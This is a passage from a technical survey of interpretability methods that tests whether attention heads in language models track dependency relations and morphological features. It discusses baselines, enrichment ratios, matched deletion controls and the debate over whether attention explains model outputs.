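| Relation | 90% of links span at most | Best head | Fixed-distance rule | Minimum share of the rule's errors that the head got right |
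|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("give up") | 1 | 99.1% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 2 | 70.4% | 70.2% | 0.7% |
| Adjective | 2 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 23.0% |
| Determiner | 3 | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88.2% |
| Direct object | 4 | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| Subject | 7 | 58.5% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Complement clause ("I think he left") | 17 | 48.8% | 12.4% | 41.6% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If the head is right in *H* per cent of cases and the rule in *R* per cent, the head must be right in at least (*H* − *R*)/(100 − *R*) of the cases the rule gets wrong. The share is exactly this minimum when the head is also right in every case the rule gets right. For verb particles, the rule left only 8.6 points to gain, and the head gained 7.7 of them.

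The right baseline depends on how much the distance varies:

- **Verb particles** are nearly always next to the verb, so only the exceptions are informative. A researcher could test the head on phrases such as "give it up", where a fixed distance of 1 fails.
- **Adjectives and modifying nouns** are usually close to the noun they modify. The fixed-distance rule is a demanding baseline for them, and the heads improve on it only a little.
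- **Determiners** defeat the rule whenever an adjective intervenes, as in "a small cat". A head that simply attended to the next noun would still get this right, so "pick the next noun" is a better baseline.
- **Subjects and objects** occur at many distances, so the researcher should compare the head with chance separately at each distance. It also helps to test a rule that picks the nearest verb.
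- **Complement clauses** vary so much in length that any fixed distance is usually wrong. A large margin over a 12.4 per cent baseline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the nearest verb on the correct side would be a fairer comparison.

Properties other than distance also matter. Vigneaux and colleagues tried to recover dependency links from the internal vectors of five models, including BERT and GPT-J, without using attention weights. In BERT, three properties of a relation explained 74 per cent of the variation in how well this worked: the average distance, the spread of distances, and the variety of words on which others depend. Recovery was worse when these words were more varied. An attention head may therefore do well on a relation because the relation involves a small set of familiar words. Testing the head on rare words would help show whether it has learned something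 more general.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models and called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10 per cent higher than that of a baseline that always chose the token at the relation's most frequent distance. In one English–Russian model, attention from English nouns to their adjectives was correct 74 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the baseline, so it failed the test.

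The training text also made a large difference. The best head for attention from verbs to their subjects reached 45 per cent in that model, against a baseline of 35, and 77 per cent in one trained on film subtitles, against a baseline of 45. Voita and colleagues suggest that the subtitles contain more first- and second-person subjects, so finding the subject matters more for translating the verb.

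#### Untrained models and rare relations

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) compared the larger version of BERT with a fixed-distance rule and an untrained copy of the model. For objects, the best head reached 86.4 per cent, the rule 40.5 per cent and the untrained copy 12.9 per cent. For adjectives, the best head reached 84.0 per cent, the rule 78.7 per cent and the untrained copy 11.1 per cent.

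The untrained copy is clearly the weaker control here, because a trained previous-token head would beat it easily.

The same study found that training BERT on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, improved its heads on some long-distance relations. For clauses that act as subjects, accuracy rose from 48.1 to 63.0 per cent. All the published percentages for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set had only 27 examples of it. The improvement would then be four more correct clauses, too few to support a conclusion about this relation.

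#### Links that one head misses

Testing heads one at a time can miss relations that several heads share. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) found one head that linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away and another that covered longer distances. Averaging up to four heads raised the accuracy of verb-to-subject attention from 62.7 to 76.0 per cent. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads and information about the words. It recovered 77 per cent of links, although part of that success may come from what the classifier learned from labelled sentences.

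Some apparent errors come from the annotation scheme. In "the cat is an animal", Universal Dependencies makes "animal" the root and attaches "is" to it, but BERT's attention looked more as if "is" were the root. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed three such conventions before scoring. The score for subjects was 76.0 per cent with the changed annotations and 70.1 per cent with the original ones. They made the changes after inspecting BERT's attention, which favours a match, so it is best to report the score under both schemes.

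A failed link test also does not show that the model lacks the relation, because the model may represent it outside attention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched several models for the units that responded most to grammatical contrasts. For agreement, such as singular "dog" with "runs", most of these units were in the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Attention units were more prominent for long-distance relations, such as "what" with "buy" in "What did she buy?"

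### What 18 languages add

English word order makes grammar and position hard to separate, so results from other languages are especially useful. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested multilingual BERT on translations of the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages. For each attention head, they built the tree that connected the words of a sentence along the strongest attention weights. They counted how many true dependency links the tree contained, ignoring direction. The baseline linked each word to the next.

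The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages. In English it recovered 47 per cent of links against the baseline's 36, and in Czech 53 against 40. However, the margin was 3 points or less in eight languages, including French (41 against 40) and Chinese (42 against 41). The researchers picked the best of 144 heads using the same sentences they scored it on, so margins this small are weak evidence.

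The results for subjects are more informative. In English, the subject is often right before the verb, and the best fixed distance recovers 39 per cent of subject links. In Hindi, the object and its modifiers usually come between the two, and the best fixed distance recovers only 10 per cent. One head in layer 3 recovered 60 per cent in English and 52 per cent in Hindi. A head that relied on a fixed distance could not do this in both languages, so the two results together are stronger evidence than the English result alone that the head links subjects and verbs. The head could still be following a simpler rule, such as attending to the nearest verb.

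Ravishankar and colleagues also trained the model to parse, which raised the best head's score to 71 per cent in English and 78 per cent in Czech. This shows that attention weights can represent dependency trees with such training. The size of the gain is less certain because the training and scoring sentences came from the same treebanks.

Limisiewicz and colleagues tested nine languages, and their method clearly failed only in Korean, where the attention heads they chose averaged 32.4 per cent, below the fixed-distance baseline of 41.8 per cent. They suggest that verb-final languages may be rarer in the model's training text. Differences in annotation may also have contributed, since they chose the Korean heads on one treebank and tested them on another. Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of a similar comparison because its treebanks follow different conventions.

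### Function words in altered English

*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text in which function words were left unchanged, shuffled, chosen to match the next word, or moved away from the edges of phrases. Other versions were trained on text with only five function words or with about 1,200 invented ones.

The 2026 study's method for scoring attention heads derives from a test of dependency links. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) used the attention between words to guess which word each one depends on, then checked the guesses against a parse. The 2026 study also finds the word with the strongest attention connection to each word, but it then counts only how often that word is a function word, without checking whether the two words are linked. The method therefore tests word class, although the study describes it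 in terms of dependencies.

The score is also not divided by the frequency of function words. This matters little when comparing the altered texts, because the study kept the number of function words constant. But a head that selected tokens at random would still select many function words, so the omission would matter for a claim that a head favors them.

For each type of test sentence, the researchers identified the head with the highest score, then used entropy to measure how widely these top heads were spread across the model. Entropy is 0 bits if the same head always scores highest. It averaged 2.74 bits for normal English and between 2.87 and 4.02 bits for the altered versions, so attention to function words was most concentrated in the model trained on normal text.

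The models trained on normal English varied widely around that average, scoring 2.47, 2.05 and 3.71 bits in three runs with different random starting points. In the third run, three of the five altered versions were more concentrated than normal English. The standard deviation for normal English, 0.86, was the second highest of the six, although the study calls the pattern stable. The experiment suggests that regular grammar encourages specialised heads, but three runs are too few to establish it.

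### Dependency labels in sentence embeddings

Role tests can also use scores other than attention. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) studied sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. The models examined average the vectors of all the tokens to produce each embedding. The researchers split the token vectors into 64 components and measured how much each component contributed to the sentence embedding. They divided each component's contribution among the dependency labels according to how often tokens with each label activated it.

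Roots, subjects and objects had the largest totals. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that the high total for roots supports the central role grammarians give them. But they don't describe adjusting the totals for how common each label is. If tokens activated the components at random, a label that made up 10 per cent of tokens would still receive about 10 per cent of the total.

This is a particular problem for roots, because every sentence has one. The study used 20,000 sentences with just over 140,000 tokens, so about 14 per cent of the tokens should be roots. Roots could therefore have a large total mainly because there are so many of them. Frequency is unlikely to explain the whole profile, however, since punctuation is common but contributed little.

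The dependency-label results are also less reliable than the part-of-speech results from the same study. The researchers used the components to predict both kinds of label. The 64-component linear version that did best on dependency relations scored about 0.42 on them and 0.81 on parts of speech, where 1 is perfect. Many components therefore mix several roles. Dividing each total by the label's share of tokens would give an enrichment ratio, and repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how far that ratio could differ from 1 by chance.

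## Testing morphological features

Morphological features are the hardest of the three kinds of annotation to test. Most features exist only for some word classes, so a preference for a class can look like a preference for a feature. Languages also mark different features. Edmiston (2020), in *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages*, tested six grammatical cases in Russian and four in German, but none in English, French or Spanish. Rare values also leave few words to count. Edmiston wanted 750 examples of each verb mood, but six French treebanks supplied only 249 imperatives.

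### When extra plurals only reflect extra nouns

Take the 20,000-word example again, with every word eligible. Suppose that only nouns carry number, that 30 per cent of them are plural, and that the rule favours nouns but ignores number:

| | All words | Selected words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, as a share of words | 20% | 28% | 1.40 |
| Plural nouns, as a share of words | 6% | 8.4% | 1.40 |
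| Plurals, as a share of nouns | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

The rule selects 168 plurals, and a random draw would contain 120 on average. Under the simplest null model this gap has a *z* of 4.8, so a researcher who tested plurals among all words would report a strong preference that does not exist. For a feature *f* that only one class *c* carries, the ratio among all words is the product of two others:

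$$\frac{P(f \mid \text{selected})}{P(f)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{selected})}{P(c)} \times \frac{P(f \mid c,\ \text{selected})}{P(f \mid c)}$$

Only the last ratio describes the feature. A feature should therefore be tested only within the word classes that carry it. For nouns, this means comparing selected nouns with all eligible nouns and shuffling selections only among nouns.

When several word classes carry a feature, each class needs its own test, and the results may not be independent. In Edmiston's French example "Les grands garçons sont tous allés" ("The tall boys all left"), all six words are plural because they agree with one another. A rule that selected the whole sentence would count six plurals because of one plural subject.

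Testing within a class leaves fewer words, which makes a real preference harder to detect. The rule selects 560 nouns, so if it favoured plurals by a ratio of 1.10, it would select about 185 instead of the 168 expected by chance, a *z* of only 1.7. Preferences involving rare values are even harder to detect. Suppose that 26 of the 2,600 verbs in the example are imperatives. The rule selects 288 verbs, so we would expect about three imperatives among them by chance. A random draw would contain none about 5 per cent of the time, so even a rule that never selected imperatives would be hard to distinguish from chance.

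### Features that duplicate a class

Some features nearly duplicate a word class, as articles do with determiners. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used a rule for removing such duplicates. For each feature, Lin found the class it most often occurred with and calculated two shares:

- **Purity** is the share of words with the feature that belong to the class.
- **Coverage** is the share of words in the class that have the feature.

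Lin dropped a feature if its purity and coverage both exceeded 0.9. If 95 per cent of the determiners in a text were articles, the article feature would have a purity of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.95, so it would be dropped. Lin also required that, for any two features, the number of words with both divided by the number with either be no more than 0.9. In a novel told in the past tense, "past" and "finite" might fail this test. Each feature also needed at least 30 examples that included at least 12 distinct words, which prevents one common verb from supplying all the imperatives. A study that selects 10 per cent of words would need a higher minimum number of examples, since the expected number selected from 30 is only three.

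These thresholds do not replace testing within classes. The plurals in the table have a purity of 1.00 but a coverage of only 0.30, so they pass, even though their ratio of 1.40 comes entirely from the nouns.

Lin's results show how much word class can contribute to a morphological feature's score. Lin searched Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model, for internal directions that matched grammatical labels. The score was the probability that a random example with the label ranks above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best direction for past tense scored 0.957. But only 128 of the 1,024 examples were verbs, and a direction that detected verbs perfectly without distinguishing their tenses would score between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on how many were past. The score for infinitives, 0.9995, is too high to come from detecting verbs alone. Comparing each form only with other verbs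 would show whether its direction distinguishes that form from the rest.

### Stems and endings

A tokenizer that splits off endings lets researchers test whether attention falls on the inflection itself. The Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") consists of the stem "ev" and three endings: "ler" for the plural, "imiz" for "our" and "den" for "from". In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026), tokenizers with 2,000 to 10,000 vocabulary items cut the word into single letters, while those with 20,000 to 32,000 split it into "ev", "lerimiz" and "den", or into "ev" and "lerimizden". Larger vocabularies can put the boundary in the wrong place, as when "evleriniz" ("your houses") becomes "evlerini" and "z".

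Suppose that a head attends only to the case ending "den". A word-level test marks the whole word as selected, so it also counts the word's plural number and possessor. A piece-level test would count only the case. Whole words are the right unit for testing which kinds of word a model attends to, but testing whether it attends to inflections calls for pieces that match real stems and endings.

Often they don't. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, compared tokenizers for 13 languages with word lists that mark the boundaries between meaningful parts. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,000 and served one language:

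| Language | Splits that fall on a real boundary | Real boundaries that the tokenizer splits |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 74% | 34% |
| Hungarian | 47% | 70% |
| English | 30% | 62% |
| German | 28% | 62% |
| Russian | 25% | 31% |
| Finnish | 19% | 35% |

The Turkish figures come from a different word list. With the Finnish tokenizer, four in five splits fall inside a stem or an ending, so a researcher would have to test only the pieces of correctly split words and report how many words remain. In Amharic, a test of ordinary pieces cannot isolate the root. The root's consonants alternate with vowels that mark tense and voice, as in "säbbärä" ("he broke") and "säbari" ("breaker"), and the script writes each consonant and the vowel after it as one character.

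Where the splits are good, the comparison set should be the pieces of the same words. If 300 nouns each consist of a stem and an ending, and the rule selects one piece from each, 150 endings would be expected by chance. A count of 180 would give a ratio of 1.20. But endings also come last, and models process the pieces of a split word differently from unsplit words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that attention to the earlier pieces of a split word was higher than attention from unsplit words to the tokens before them in layers 1 and 2 of Llama 2 7B, and lower in layers 3 to 17. It attributes this to the model assembling the word from its pieces. Names that split into two pieces but have no ending are a useful control. If the rule selects their second pieces just as often, inflection is not the cause.

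### What existing studies found

Few studies have tested attention against morphological features in richly inflected languages, though some come close. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* covers Turkish, Swahili and Hindi, but counts broad types of token rather than morphological features. Content tokens received only 9 to 20 per cent of the attention. Voita and colleagues compared translation from English into Russian, German and French, but could draw no strong conclusion about how the target language's morphology affected the accuracy of syntactic heads.

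#### Agreement in three BERT models

Edmiston's test of agreement is the most direct. It used 2,000 English, 2,000 German and 1,521 French sentences in which the subject and verb agree in number. In French and German, the subject always had a determiner, an adjective and a noun. For each agreeing word, Edmiston used a chi-square score to measure whether its attention favoured the other agreeing words, then averaged the scores for each head. One French head, six English heads and eight German heads, out of 144 in each model, exceeded the usual 5 per cent threshold. No head exceeded it for words outside the agreeing group.

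A previous-token head like the one in GPT-2 could produce this result. In "Les grands garçons sont", it would attend from "grands" to "Les", from "garçons" to "grands" and from "sont" to "garçons". Words elsewhere in the sentence mostly attend to each other, so the head would also pass the control. Five of the German heads scored between 8.55 and 8.61, and if all five simply attended to the previous token, that would explain such similar scores more easily than five separate ways of tracking agreement.

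The threshold is also doubtful, because attention weights are not counts. If a head gave all its attention to the agreeing words, its score would be (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is their expected share. This score is 4 when *e* is 0.20 and 19 when it is 0.05, so the same behaviour scores higher in longer sentences.

Every subject in the data agreed with its verb, so the test cannot separate agreement from the subject-verb dependency. Sentences such as "The dogs near the house bark", where a noun closer to the verb differs in number from the subject, would be more informative.

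As with dependency links, a model may hold morphological information outside its attention weights. Edmiston also trained simple classifiers to read features from the models' internal vectors. For Russian case, the classifiers scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for an untrained model. Attention patterns may contain less of this information. *Decoding Probing* (2024) trained classifiers to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and found that attention across many heads supported grammatical distinctions, "but not much on morphology".

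#### Parsers that attend to features

Vania, Grivas and Lopez (2018), in *What do character-level models learn about morphology?*, studied attention to morphological features themselves. Their parsers for Finnish, German, Czech and Russian predate the use of transformers for parsing. To decide whether a noun depended on a given word, each parser distributed attention over that word's dictionary form and morphological features.

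When the noun was nominative, the Czech and Russian parsers attended to the other word's gender and number, which makes sense because subjects agree with verbs in these languages. In German, and for most other relations, the parsers attended most to the dictionary form. They also sometimes attended to aspect, polarity and verb form. Vania and colleagues suspect that these features only indicated that the word was a verb, which would be another case of the duplication problem.

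The profile is descriptive, covers only correct predictions and has no significance test. The parser could also bypass the features through a learned gate, so a large weight did not guarantee a large effect. Verbs have no case in these languages, so the profile could not show case when the other word was a verb, yet case mattered most of the features in a separate experiment. Adding correct case labels to a character-based Czech parser raised its labelled attachment score from 91.2 to 92.3, close to the 92.5 of a parser with every feature.

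#### Inflection in German news

In *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, Beyer and Frassinelli (2025) come closest to an enrichment test, though they use an attribution method instead of attention. They trained a German BERT to sort newspaper texts into eight topics and scored each word with SHAP, which estimates how much a word contributes to the chosen label. They then used manual annotations to compare the highest-scoring 10 per cent of words in correctly classified texts with all the words in texts on the same topic.

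In texts about politics and foreign conflicts, nominative nouns were over-represented and accusative nouns under-represented. The printed formula divides by all words, not just nouns, so a general surplus of nouns could raise both figures. But it could not raise one and lower the other, so the mix of cases among the selected nouns must have changed. The under-representation of subjunctive verbs in four topics is a less secure result, because even a small shortage of verbs would contribute to it.

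Beyer and Frassinelli suggest that the case result reflects grammatical roles, since German nominative and accusative forms often look the same. Testing nominative nouns that are not subjects, such as "Lehrer" in "Er ist Lehrer" ("He is a teacher"), could show whether case or grammatical role explains the result. Adjectives with no specified case were over-represented in five topics. German adjectives after "is" take no case ending, and the study groups them with adjectives before nouns, so this result may reflect a preference for adjectives in that position. The study ran dozens of tests and describes no correction for multiple testing, so isolated findings, such as a shortage of first-person verbs in the culture topic, deserve little weight.

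#### Turkish heatmaps

Altinok's heatmaps are examples, with no statistical test. One figure shows how a model analysed a single sentence under five tokenizers, and Altinok concludes from it that very large vocabularies make inflections on words other than verbs less visible. But the figure merges the scores for part of speech, dependency and morphology, giving the most weight to the task with the largest error. It also sums the scores of a word's pieces and divides the total evenly among them, so it cannot show whether a stem or an ending mattered. The models' accuracy on morphological features was only 26 to 31 per cent, so the heatmaps are weak evidence of how a model uses those features.

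### Scrambling one property at a time

*What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) offers a better design. Antall and Saha built an Amharic tokenizer that gives related words a shared root token, and tested it on finding names in news text. It scored 9.1 points higher than a standard tokenizer on a 100-point accuracy scale, but it also cut words into more pieces, which could have raised the score by itself.

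They therefore trained a control that had the same vocabulary and cut every word in the same places, but assigned the root tokens at random. The control achieved 4.3 of the 9.1 points, leaving 4.9 for the real roots after rounding. A second implementation gave 4.7.

Real roots also differ from random ones in frequency, since some roots have many forms. Another control shuffled roots among words while keeping the number of words per root, and a stricter version shuffled them only among words of similar frequency. Real roots still scored 2.9 and 5.2 points higher, respectively, but each advantage disappeared in one of five training runs, so these results are less reliable.

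An attention study can borrow this approach by scrambling only the feature labels:

1. Keep the texts, the selected words and their classes fixed.
2. Group the distinct nouns by frequency and by number of pieces.
3. Within each group, shuffle the labels "singular" and "plural" among the nouns, giving every occurrence of a noun the same new label.
4. Recalculate the enrichment ratio, and repeat many times.

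If the real labels give a higher ratio than nearly all the shuffled ones, noun frequency, splitting and a general preference for nouns do not explain the result.

This shuffle does not suit forms whose label depends on the sentence, but such forms allow a closer comparison. Vania and colleagues give the Russian word "pis'mo" ("letter"), which is accusative in "Masha reads a letter" and nominative in "There's a letter on the table". The two uses share the same spelling, length, overall frequency and pieces, so these cannot explain any difference in how often a rule selects them. Position and grammatical role still could, because the two sentences may differ in word order, and the nominative use is a subject while the accusative use is an object.

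## Testing whether the model uses the selected tokens

To test whether the model uses the tokens that receive attention, researchers change those tokens or the attention weights and measure the effect on the output. None of the controls described so far tests this.

### Why attention does not establish use

A token can receive attention and contribute almost nothing, as the distant commas and articles in Mistral-7B apparently did. Even when a head takes information from a token, later layers can cancel the head's output.

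A position can also matter because its vector contains information from other words, even if the word at that position is unimportant. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how much small text classifiers mix information between positions. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token influenced the vector at a given position, then calculated the entropy of these influences. They scaled the entropy so that 0 means one token has all the influence and 1 means all tokens have equal influence. On sentences from film reviews, the average was 0.93 for a recurrent network and 0.73 for a transformer. In a 19-token sentence, 0.73 corresponds to about nine equally influential tokens.

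Sparse attention, which gives many positions a weight of exactly zero, did not solve this problem. On longer film reviews, the correlation between attention and the importance of input tokens fell as attention became sparser.

### Selectors that signal the answer

Some systems have a selector that picks tokens and a predictor that sees only those tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain why this design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The selector can determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of tokens, for example by picking commas for one label and full stops for another. A grammatical test would then find a strong and real excess of punctuation that revealed nothing about the evidence in the text.

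To look for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On long film reviews with two possible labels, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time when the system's selector and predictor learned together, and 54 per cent of the time when they were trained separately.

The pattern of positions also reveals the length of the text, which might help predict the label. Length is unlikely to explain the 69 per cent, because a classifier that used the length and punctuation counts of the whole review reached only 51 per cent. The evidence is weaker for news topics, where both classifiers reached about 41 per cent against a chance level of 25. Neither result proves that the predictor used the signal.

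The selected tokens can also fail to show the basis for a selector's decision without being a code. Suppose the selector classifies a review as negative because of "a waste of two hours", but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor will probably also classify the review as negative, and a reader will see a sensible adjective that played no part in the selector's decision.

A selector can learn such a code when it is part of the system and learns from the predictor's success. This risk does not arise when an analyst ranks the attention weights of an ordinary model after training.

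### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention explains an output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different attention should produce a different output. They mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the resulting vectors with one set of attention weights.

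Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to measure how well attention agreed with other rankings of word importance. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On long film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting one word at a time. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 69 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately, the τ with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the recurrent network's mixing of information between positions caused much of the disagreement.

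To test the second expectation, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, they could move attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. A partial exception was the task of identifying diabetes from hospital notes, where a positive prediction often depended on a few telling words.

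Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention instead of moving it. In their main comparison, the model attended to whole sentences. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They then repeated the test, this time setting the weight of a randomly chosen sentence to zero.

Across four datasets, removing the most attended sentence changed the label in 8 to 12 per cent of documents, while removing a random sentence from the same documents did not. The reverse happened in about 1 to 3 per cent, so attention gave some information about which sentences were important. But removing the most attended sentence left the label unchanged in at least 85 per cent of documents in every dataset. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since several sentences may each be enough to identify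 a topic.

They also removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the label changed. In models that mixed information before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights in their experiments separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false.

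They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by training models with equal weights on every position. They compared these models with ones that learned their attention weights, using F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. On one news task, equal weights lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960. A task that barely needs attention cannot show whether attention explains a decision, so they dropped this task and another news task. They also retrained the same design from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies without any attempt to change it.

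Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. The models did so with nearly the same F1 scores as the originals. This confirmed that very different attention can accompany similar outputs, even when one set of trained parameters is used for every text.

Finally, they used the weights to guide a simple model that processed each word without its neighbours:

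| Task | Equal weights | Weights from the original model | Weights from the imitating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much better guides than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they contain information about which words help with the task. But this does not show that the original model relied on those words, because a hand-made list of emotional words might also help a simple model with film reviews.

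Jain and Wallace agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that different attention weights can produce the same output, but the two pairs disagree about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to identify the words responsible for the output, which is harder to claim when other weights would explain it equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that a plausible explanation need not be the only one, though they also advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. A claim that the model used the selected tokens has to meet Jain and Wallace's stricter standard.

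### Altered attention in translation

The effect of changing attention can depend on the class of the word that a model is about to produce. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a recurrent model that translated German into English. They changed the attention for one output word at a time, kept the rest of the translation fixed, and checked whether the model still produced the same word:

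| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three changes | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |

In one example, the model still translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" after the researchers moved the attention to "alle" ("all"). The 68 and 21 per cent figures are lower bounds, because other changes might also have preserved the output. (Coincidentally, function words also make up 68 per cent of the translations.) Punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker counted as function words, but leaving out the marker, commas and full stops lowers the 68 per cent only to about 64.

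Moradi and colleagues suggest that function words depend more on the English already written than on the German source. Predictability could explain this better than word class. Two of the content words that most often survived were "bit" and "course", which are easy to guess after "a little" and "of".

The results for content words are more favourable to attention than the 21 per cent. Removing the most attended source position changed 85 per cent of content words, while keeping only that position preserved 83 per cent. But the study did not remove random source positions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 85 per cent depended on removing the most attended position rather than any other.

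### Deleting selected tokens and matched controls

Attention-selected nouns and adjectives may affect an output simply because nouns and adjectives usually do. A fair test compares them with unselected words of the same kind:

1. Record the probability of the model's original answer.
2. Delete or replace the selected words and record the probability of that answer again.
3. For each selected word, draw an unselected word from the same text with the same word class and a similar frequency and position. Words that split into tokens should also have the same number of pieces.
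4. Delete or replace this control set in the same way, and repeat with many control sets.
5. Compare the effect of the selected words with the effects of the controls.

If *S* is the selected set, *C<sub>r</sub>* is one of *R* control sets, *x* is the text and *y* is the original answer, the effect of a deletion and the advantage of the selected words are

$$\Delta(S) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{-S})}, \qquad A = \Delta(S) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta(C_r)$$

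The following invented figures show why matching matters. For simplicity, each kind of control has one typical result:

| Words deleted | Probability of the original answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Selected words | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Random words | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Random words of the same class, frequency and position | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The selected words have an advantage of 0.35 over random words but only 0.03 over words matched for class, frequency and position. Knowing that the model attended to these words therefore adds little to knowing those three properties.

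In a deletion test, Dangal and Shakya replaced the prepositions before a target word with line breaks. In the control, they replaced content words instead, matching only the number of words. With a window of 50 tokens in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, the target's probability fell by 0.094 without the prepositions and by 0.063 in the control. This suggests that prepositions affect the model's predictions. The experiment does not test whether highly attended prepositions affect them more than others do, which would require other prepositions as the control.

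Matching is impossible if the rule selects every adjective in a text, since no unselected adjective remains. Redundancy causes a different problem. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same job, removing either alone has little effect, while removing both has a large one. Similarly, if a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting one may change nothing even though the model uses both. Deleting groups of words as well as single ones helps, as does testing how much of the answer the selected words preserve on their own.

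Setting an attention weight to zero is a narrower test than deleting a word, because it blocks only one route from a position. Information from the word may still reach the output through other heads, layers or positions.

### Unnatural inputs

Deletion can create text unlike the model's training data. "The film was superb" without "was" is ungrammatical, so the output may change because the sentence is odd rather than because the model relied on "was". Deletion also shifts the position of every later word. Matched controls help because deleting them damages the text in similar ways, but deleting one word can still do more damage than deleting another of the same class.

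Replacing a word with another of the same class usually keeps the sentence grammatical, but the replacement has its own meaning. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" tests the effect of adding "dreadful" as well as removing "superb", so researchers should average over several replacements. Some methods use a second language model to generate replacements that fit the context.

Another remedy is to hide words at random, with probabilities that depend on their importance scores. The model then sees many partly hidden versions of the text, without a fixed cut-off for which words stay. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that an earlier version of this test was unfair because different scoring methods kept different numbers of words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept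 17. The random scores preserved the output better (0.132 against 0.052), although they contained no information about importance.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score *s<sub>i</sub>* to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the *m* words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09 would keep an average of 35.5 per cent of the four words. If the target is 55 per cent, taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.55 and leave the ranking of the words unchanged. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the hidden words become vectors of zeros, which are still unlike natural text.

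### Tests on newer language models

The more recent tests use transformers, though mostly small open models from 2024 or earlier. Huang and Chan compared last-layer attention with random scores on versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Keeping highly attended words preserved the output better than keeping random ones. The average scores were 0.493 against 0.427 in one model and 0.461 against 0.365 in the other.

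Removing highly attended words had a larger effect than removing random ones in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The averages were close, at 0.768 for attention against 0.779 for random scores and 0.507 against 0.499, but one dataset of yes-or-no questions had scores several times higher than the rest and dominated the first pair. Without that dataset, the first pair is about 0.57 against 0.50. Attention is therefore a weak but not useless guide to importance in these models.

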